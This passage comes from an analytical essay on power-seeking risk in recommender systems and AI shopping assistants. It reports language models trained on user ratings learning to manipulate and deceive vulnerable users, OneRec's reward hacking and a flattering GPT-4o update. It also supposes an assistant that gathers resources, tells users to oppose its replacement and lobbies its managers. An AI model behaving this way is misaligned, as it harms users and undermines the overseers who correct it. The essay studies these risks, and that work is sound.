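Retention is also a poor signal for this purpose. Cai and colleagues point out that it is hard to divide credit for a return visit among the items or slates that came before it. *AURO* (2023), which describes tests on a short-video platform with about 25 million active users, found the signal noisy and sometimes affected by other parts of the platform. The study averaged returns over seven days to reduce the noise, and limited the number of algorithms it tried because poor ones could bore or annoy people.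 A ranker looking for an unusual way to influence users would face the same limits on experimentation.

### More power from the same slates

Greater capability can give a ranker more power even if its possible slates stay the same. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events. From each position, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.

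Suppose half of a feed's users click only on sport and half only on music. A ranker that can't tell them apart gets a click with probability 0.5 whichever topic it shows. A ranker that can tell them apart can make the probability anything from 0 to 1. The second ranker has more power in Tarsney's sense, but the users are as free to choose as before. Tarsney notes that power need not come at anyone's expense. If every member of a group would accept anyone's choice of pizza, each of them has complete power over the order.

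Tarsney then considers agents with random goals. He assumes that the random process doesn't favour any outcome, can produce any kind of goal and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position that offers the larger set.

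Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. An adaptation of his proof to a user who might end up interested in politics, sport or music, or might leave, shows why. Suppose a ranker can choose between two kinds of influence:

- Exclusion: it can rule out any one of the four outcomes, leaving the others equally likely.
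- Promotion: it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

A ranker that earns 1 whenever the user stays, whatever their interests, does better with exclusion, because ruling out departure earns it 1 and promotion earns at most 5/6. A ranker that sells concert tickets and earns 1 only from music fans does better with promotion, which earns 1/2 compared with 1/3 for exclusion. Neither kind of influence gives more power for every goal. Tarsney describes this as the difference between agents that are easy to please, which mainly want to avoid a few bad outcomes, and agents that are hard to please, which want to make a few good outcomes likely.

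This difficulty disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position could serve any goal better. Near-absolute power is almost as useful. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless they can do very well without it or seeking it has serious downsides. He expects it to predict much less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have limited control and seeking more power is risky.

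A ranker is far from having near-absolute power, because users can close the app and engineers can change the weights or replace the model. We can therefore infer little from Tarsney's results about which slates a ranker will choose.

### When influence is worth the risk

Even when power would be useful, trying to get it may not be worthwhile. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examines this question in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He lists three sets of conditions for the kind of power-seeking that worries people most:

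- Agency: the system acts on plans, considers plans that involve seeking power and carries out the plan it chooses.
- Motivation: it aims at outcomes far enough in the future to leave time for gaining power and using it.
- Incentives: its best plan for seeking power is better, by its own standards, than its best alternative.

Kuaishou's retention policy has a long horizon, but it sets eight weights for each request and doesn't search through plans. A LinkedIn-style predictor neither plans nor has a long horizon. Greater planning ability would help a ranker meet the agency conditions but not the motivation condition.

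Carlsmith breaks the incentives down into the chance of success and four attitudes: satisfaction with the best alternative, ambition for what power would bring, inhibition about the steps needed to get it, and aversion to failure. An employee tempted to steal $10 million, for example, would consider how much she likes her job, what she could do with the money while on the run, whether she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

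A ranker trained on clicks has no scruples, but it can still lose clicks. Suppose ordinary slates would earn 100 clicks from a user over a year. A series of slates meant to make the user dependent on the feed would earn 120 if it worked, allowing for clicks lost on the way, and 60 if it drove the user away. With probability p of success, the series is worthwhile when

120p + 60(1 − p) > 100,

which requires p to be above 2/3. If better predictions raised p from 0.5 to 0.8, the series would earn 108 clicks on average and beat the ordinary slates. But better predictions would improve the ordinary slates too. If these now earned 110 clicks, the series would no longer be worthwhile. Greater capability therefore makes influence more attractive only when it improves the results of influence by more than it improves ordinary recommendations.

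Carlsmith argues that much of the classic case for AI risk assumes a system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system could ignore the consequences of failure and avoid any method it was inhibited from using. A ranker can act only through people's responses to its slates, so failure is a serious possibility. Thorstad distinguishes seeking some power from seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Evidence that a ranker makes people more loyal to a feed would support only the claim that it seeks some power.

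Carlsmith also distinguishes option control, which shapes what a system can do, from motivation control, which shapes what it aims at. He points out that societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Restricting a ranker to ordering items is option control, while a path-specific objective that gives no credit for changing users' interests is motivation control. A more capable ranker could do more within the same restriction, so its objective would matter more.

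### Could a ranker get people to act for it?

A ranker's users can do things that it can't, such as organise a protest or write a post. A large platform's catalogue already includes appeals for money, practical instructions and political campaigns. A ranker that planned well and knew a lot about the world could show a call to protest to the people most likely to go, and then show footage of the protest to those most likely to join the next one. Publishers might respond by supplying more such posts. Ofer made a similar argument about a sales chatbot that can only write.

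Existing experiments probably underestimate how far reordering could change people. Hardt and colleagues note that the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on a platform's performative power, because another action might have a larger effect. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), gives such a bound because it tested only particular ways of reordering posts. Nobody has searched a real catalogue for the ordering that would influence people most. *Performative Prediction* suggests measuring performative power in advance to judge whether a platform could plausibly cause a specific change.

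A sceptic can reply that no catalogue contains the sequence of posts a ranker would need. A system that generates text could add a missing instruction or answer a reader's doubts, but a ranker can only select from posts that people wrote for their own purposes. In Hardt and colleagues' model, creators' alternatives also limit what a platform can get them to do. If a video maker earns 500 dollars a month from one feed and could earn 400 elsewhere, the feed can't get them to make changes that would cost them more than 100 dollars a month.

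The sceptic can add that training would never reveal such a sequence. Suppose it consists of six kinds of post, and exploration shows each kind a tenth of the time. About one user in a million would see all six in the right order, or 1,000 users out of a billion. A test on so few people could reliably detect a change in retention only if it were about 4.4 percentage points or more. If the sequence required six particular posts, each shown one time in a thousand, almost certainly none of a billion users would see it by chance.

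The objection about training is strong for rankers that learn from their logs. It is weaker for a planner with enough outside knowledge to work out a sequence of recommendations that no user has seen, because it wouldn't have to find the sequence by trial and error. The planner's objective would still have to count the results, which could take months to appear and could be in other people's behaviour. The existing evidence gives little reason to expect present rankers to plan this way, but it doesn't show that a planner with a suitable objective could do little more than they do.

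The two sides disagree about facts that researchers could investigate:

- How much more the most influential ordering of existing posts could change what people do outside the feed than the orderings tested so far.
- Whether these effects build up over months or fade as people get used to them.
- Whether each step towards a large effect increases reward by itself, so that a ranker could learn the steps one at a time.
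- Whether people's actions outside the feed lead to later clicks or visits that training counts.
- Whether rankers with more outside knowledge earn more reward by finding what people already like or by changing what they like.

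## Generative and agentic recommenders

A ranker can only choose from items that people have already made, which limits how far even a very capable one could influence its users. Engineers now build recommenders with methods from language models and often call them "generative", which suggests that this limit has gone. The word covers four different changes:

- Producing the identifiers of catalogue items token by token. A token is one unit from a fixed vocabulary, such as part of a word.
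- Writing explanations or conversation around the items.
- Creating the items themselves.
- Acting through tools or on a user's behalf.

The argument about rankers had four premises: the system optimises an objective, its outputs affect later reward, training or selection takes those effects into account, and the system can find outputs that produce them. The table shows which premises each change affects.

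| Change | New outputs | New causal reach | Premises affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing identifiers | None that users see | None | Ability, and optimisation where one model replaces several stages |
| Writing text | Claims, questions and advice | What users believe about items and tell the system | Effects on later reward, and ability |
| Creating items | Posts, pictures and videos made to order | What new content can do to people, without waiting for a creator | Effects on later reward, and ability |
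| Acting | Messages, orders and payments | Accounts, money and people outside the feed | Effects on later reward, and ability |

None of these changes determines whether a recommender's later effects count toward its reward. A recommender could talk, make videos and spend money while being rewarded only for the next click.

### How a recommender writes out an item

A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, but a large video service has billions of items and gains more every minute, too many for each to have its own token. Semantic IDs solve this by giving each item a short sequence of codes, with similar items sharing their first codes.

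*OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from Kuaishou, describes how to assign each video three codes. A model turns the video's caption, speech, cover and sample frames into lists of numbers, and training brings these closer together for videos that appeal to the same people. The system then groups the videos into clusters and records the nearest cluster centre as each video's first code. It subtracts that centre from the video's numbers and repeats the process on the remainder twice more to get the other two codes.

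Suppose, for simplicity, that each video is represented by a single number, and one video's number is 7.3. If the first centres are 0, 5 and 10, the nearest is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the next centres are −2, 0 and 2, the nearest is 2, which leaves 0.3. If the final centres are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, the nearest is 0.4. A video at 7.1 would get the same first two codes but a different third one.

The recommender learns to predict the codes of the next video from the user's history. Its loss for one video is

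−Σ log P(code | history, earlier codes).

If the model gives the three correct codes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, their product is 0.16 and the loss is about 1.83. To produce recommendations, the system usually runs a beam search, which tracks several partial sequences at once. Suppose the first code is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two second codes have probability 0.5 each, so either sequence has probability 0.30. After B, one code has probability 0.9, so that sequence has probability 0.36. A search that always took the most likely next code would start with A and miss the more probable sequence.

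Finally, the system looks up which video has each ID. With 8,192 codes at each of three levels, there are about 550 billion possible IDs, so a catalogue of a billion videos would use at most about one in 550. An ID with no matching video can't be shown to anyone, so users still receive a slate of existing items even though the model generates tokens.

### HSTU and PLUM

Meta uses "generative" in a looser sense. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) represent a user's history as a sequence x₀, a₀, x₁, a₁, … of items alternating with the user's actions on them. Their model finds candidates by estimating the probability of each possible next item, and ranks them by estimating how the user would act on each one. They call the design HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Units) and report that it improved metrics in live tests by 12.4 per cent.

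*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that processes histories of about 16,000 events. It merges each action with its item, which halves the sequence length, and hides the candidates' actions because the input would otherwise contain the answer. Meta has fully deployed it, and Ding and colleagues report increases of 4 to 8 per cent in consumption and engagement. The model still minimises cross-entropy on logged responses and sorts candidates by predicted scores, so it solves the same supervised problem as LinkedIn's ranker. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes scaling up sequence models for advertisements too.

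YouTube's PLUM is built on Google's Gemini, a pretrained language model. He, Heldt and colleagues (*PLUM*, 2025) added semantic IDs to Gemini's vocabulary and trained it further on a mixture of viewing histories and video descriptions. They then trained it to produce the IDs of videos that users had clicked on, favouring clicks with a higher hand-designed reward. Fewer than 5 per cent of the IDs it produces match no video. The rest join a pool of candidates, which later stages rank.

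He and colleagues compared adding PLUM's candidates with adding the same number of extra candidates from the best existing retrieval model. On YouTube's short videos, PLUM raised the click rate by 4.96 per cent and the number of engaged users by 0.28 per cent. It also drew on far more of the catalogue, with 95 per cent of its impressions spread across 13 times as many short videos. A later system, *Token Factory* (2026), improved a PLUM model's ability to predict the next video by 2.0 per cent on past data, and its engineers tested it on YouTube's home page.

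PLUM also gives some evidence on whether outside knowledge makes a ranker more capable. Without extra training on YouTube data, starting from a language model instead of random weights raised the share of next videos that appeared in the model's top ten predictions from 0.19 to 0.23. With that training, the share rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Most of the model's useful knowledge of videos and viewers came from YouTube itself. The test measured next-video prediction, so it can't show whether wider knowledge would help a ranker carry out a longer strategy.

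A recommender can also use these methods without generating items. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) adds a ranking component to a language model and scores a large set of candidates in one pass. The tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) notes that Google, Kuaishou and Meta also use semantic IDs as inputs to ordinary ranking models.

### Reinforcement learning in OneRec

OneRec comes closest to replacing the cascade with one model. The Kuaishou team first trained it to predict the next video, but it learned to reproduce what the old recommender had shown. They therefore added reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second network that scores OneRec's candidate videos. This P-Score combines predicted responses such as clicks, long views and likes.

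For a sample of users, OneRec generates 512 videos each. The training method compares each video's reward rᵢ with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Four videos with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes videos with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and limits the size of each change.

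OneRec's reinforcement learning has a short horizon. Each reward belongs to one video, and the formula has no discounted sum of later visits, so training doesn't reward a video for making a user easier to serve next month. This makes OneRec's training closer to a contextual bandit than to Kuaishou's retention policy. Selection by the engineers can still favour longer-term effects, because they judged OneRec by time spent in the app and by how much people used it over seven days.

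In a one-week live test, users spent as much time in the app with OneRec on its own as with the old system, but likes fell by 2.00 per cent on the main app. When the reward model also chose among OneRec's proposals, time in the app rose by 0.54 per cent on the main app and by 1.24 per cent on Kuaishou Lite, a slimmer version. Kuaishou then gave OneRec about a quarter of the traffic in both apps' feeds and all of it in its local-services business, where sales had risen by 21 per cent. These figures come from the system's developers.

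The *OneRec Technical Report* also describes two unwanted effects. One appeared in an experiment that rewarded the model only for the predicted chance that a user would watch a video. Letting the model learn from its own current proposals, instead of those of an earlier version, raised this prediction by 5.61 per cent but time in the app by only 0.04 per cent. The team attributes the gap to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model raised its score with little improvement in what the score was supposed to measure. The second effect was that OneRec showed more clips from accounts that recycle viral videos. The engineers reduced the reward for these clips once their share passed a limit, which cut their exposure by 9.59 per cent without reducing watch time.

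Neither case shows an instrumental strategy. OneRec optimised a flawed reward directly, one video at a time, and could do so without changing its users first. The reinforcement learning also led it to generate many IDs that matched no video. Fewer than half were valid until a separate reward for valid IDs raised the share to 95 per cent.

### The 2026 versions

By November 2026, Kuaishou had spent more than nine months running its generative models on a shared system, *RecoGEM* (2026), which serves over 400 million people a day. Generative recommenders often keep other stages after generation. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a test on Kwai, the company's app in Brazil, where generated candidates supply 57 per cent of impressions but still pass through ranking and re-ranking. Adding separate generators for watch time, sharing and new videos raised usage time by 0.37 per cent and the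 number of users who returned after seven days by 0.19 per cent. On Kuaishou's main feed, *SWIM* chooses among lists built from 60 candidates.

Other versions reason before they recommend. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) explains that two earlier Kuaishou models could write out their reasoning, but this did not improve their results. The team then taught the model what the item codes mean in ordinary language and gave its reasoning a fixed structure, in which it infers a user's interests from past behaviour, traces how they developed and then names the next item. With these changes, reasoning improved the model's results on several of Kuaishou's benchmarks. Kuaishou also held a public competition on such models, according to *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026).

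This kind of reasoning brings a recommender closer to the cricket example, where the ranker needed information about how people become fans. But OneReason uses what it learns about how interests developed to predict a user's next choice, not to change it.

*OneLatent* (2026) keeps its reasoning inside the network instead of writing it out. In a September test on local-services advertising in the Kuaishou app, it raised advertisers' spending by 5.157 per cent, and it now handles all the traffic in that setting. Its success was measured by advertising income, but it still chose from existing advertisements.

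### When the recommender can talk

A ranker can put a kettle at the top of a page, but a conversational recommender can also tell the user that cheaper kettles break within a year, whether or not this appears in any listing. It can ask what the kettle is for, respond to doubts and try another argument. This makes the user's beliefs much easier to influence, and the user's replies provide information that a click log lacks. Amazon introduced a conversational shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2024. *GenRec* describes Spotify's GLIDE, which treats finding a podcast as an instruction-following task.

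Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive conversation can be in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, then rated it again. The table gives the shift in percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

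| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Some later practised against the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at a debater's speed and length, about 55 words per message instead of 294. The AI seems to have been persuasive largely because it could fit many factual claims into a conversation, and the claims didn't have to be accurate.

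The AI could also change what people did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

This is strong evidence that the AI can persuade people, at least paid participants who agreed to a long text conversation. It isn't evidence of an instrumental strategy, because the researchers gave the AI the goal of persuading people and told it which approach to use.

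At the follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the AI's effect faded at a steady rate over ten months, it would lose about 17 per cent of what remained each month. Even with an unlimited horizon, one conversation would then be worth less than six months of its initial effect, whereas the break-even example assumed a permanent change. A system that needed to keep someone persuaded would have to talk to them again, so their continued attention would be useful as a means to that end.

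### Training on users' approval

Companies can train a conversational system on user ratings, such as a thumbs up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

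Such targeting is hard to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of users are vulnerable. Honest replies earn a good rating from 70 per cent of ordinary users and 50 per cent of vulnerable ones, while manipulative replies earn one from 10 and 90 per cent respectively. A system that is honest with everyone earns good ratings from 69.6 per cent of users. Manipulating everyone lowers this to 11.6 per cent, but manipulating only the vulnerable users raises it to 70.4 per cent. The overall rating therefore rises by less than one percentage point, and a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with vulnerable users.

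Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender also treated susceptible users differently, but it gave up clicks first and got more later. Williams and Carroll's models manipulated users to get good ratings, and didn't have to give up good ratings first. This result shows that training can find and exploit a weakness in the people who supply the reward. It is weaker evidence that a system would cultivate such people over months. The users were also simulated, and the researchers chose how many were vulnerable.

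Williams and Carroll warn against relying on further safety training, or on other language models to filter out bad replies during training, although both may look promising. A milder form of the problem reached real users through an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The company said one likely cause was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

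### Feeds of generated items

Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora app, two feeds of AI-generated video, launched in September 2025. In both, users describe the video they want, a generator makes it, and a recommender decides who else sees it. The recommender still only orders items and has no control over what the generator makes, though its catalogue can grow much faster. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts and that users summon AI systems into public political debates.

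A recommender would gain that control if it could have an item made for a particular user. *From Raw IDs to Semantic Planning* (2026) proposes a possible future system that comes close. The system would first predict what the next item should be about and then choose a specific item. An engineer could also pass that prediction to a video generator.

A recommender that can generate content would weaken the objection that no catalogue contains the posts needed to have a large effect on someone. It could make a video that the catalogue lacks, in the user's dialect and about the user's town. It would still have to discover which video would have the effect, and its objective would have to reward that effect. As with better prediction, generation would increase the recommender's incentive to persuade people only if it improved persuasion more than it improved ordinary recommendations.

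### A shopping assistant that gains tools

Suppose an online shop's assistant receives a reward of 1 for every sale and at first ranks products for a customer called Mina. At this stage it can encourage her to return only by showing her things she likes, as rankers trained on retention do. The shop then enables the assistant to converse, remember, send messages and make purchases.

Once the assistant can hold a conversation, it can ask Mina what she needs, but it forgets her answers when she leaves. It can also ask her to complain if the shop plans to replace it. This is the first stage where it could openly ask someone to keep it running, though the GPT-4o protests needed no request from the model.

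Memory makes it worthwhile for an assistant to gather information even when doing so lowers immediate sales. Suppose Mina buys something on 20 per cent of her visits. Many questions about her home and budget bore her and lower the chance to 15 per cent on that visit, but remembered answers raise it to 25 per cent on every later visit. Without memory, the questions lose 0.05 expected sales each time. With memory, they break even after one later visit and produce a net gain after two. The answers would also help an assistant whose objective was fewer returned goods, so they fit the definition of a resource. They also give Mina a reason to stay, since a rival assistant would have to start again.

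Messaging lets the assistant reach Mina when she isn't shopping. Suppose she visits in half of all months, and each visit brings an average of 0.25 sales. A reminder raises the chance of a visit this month to 60 per cent, which adds 0.025 expected sales, but there is a 4 per cent chance that it annoys her into deleting the app afterwards. She would have made an average of 1.375 purchases over the other 11 months, so that risk is an expected loss of 0.055 sales. An assistant that counts only this month's sales sends the reminder, and one that counts the whole year's doesn't, so here a longer horizon makes the assistant less intrusive. An assistant that can message anyone can also contact the managers who decide whether to keep it.

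The ability to make purchases gives the assistant a resource it can store and exchange. Suppose it may spend up to £50 a month without asking. It could buy Mina a £40 yearly membership that saves her only £15 but raises her chance of visiting each month from 50 to 80 per cent. Expected sales for the year would rise from 1.5 to 2.4, while Mina would lose £25. If the assistant had access to other shops, it could also buy data or computing power to improve its sales. It would then resemble the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. The company behind a ranker also resembles that agent, but the ranker itself doesn't.

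| Added ability | Resources it could gather | How it could secure continued use |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Answers it can use until Mina leaves | Persuade her to return, or to oppose its replacement |
| Memory | Lasting information about her | Make a rival less convenient |
| Messaging | Information and help from other people | Remind her to return, or write to its managers |
| Purchasing | Memberships, data and paid services | Buy something that ties her to the shop |

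The assistant might never take these opportunities. If training rewarded each conversation separately, the membership would bring it no reward for visits later in the year. But while a ranker has to get a long horizon from training or selection, an assistant built on a language model may get one from its instructions. The shop could tell it to maximise Mina's purchases this year, much as Hackenburg and colleagues gave their AI a goal and a strategy in a prompt. If the assistant can plan, it can then take later sales into account.

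The shop can restrict the assistant again by requiring Mina's approval for every purchase. OpenAI did this with Instant Checkout, introduced in September 2025, which let people buy from some shops inside ChatGPT after confirming the order. Confirmation would probably stop a membership that Mina didn't know about, but it protects her less when the assistant also argues for buying. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, participants always made the final decision themselves, yet the AI increased their gifts three times as much as the canvassers did.
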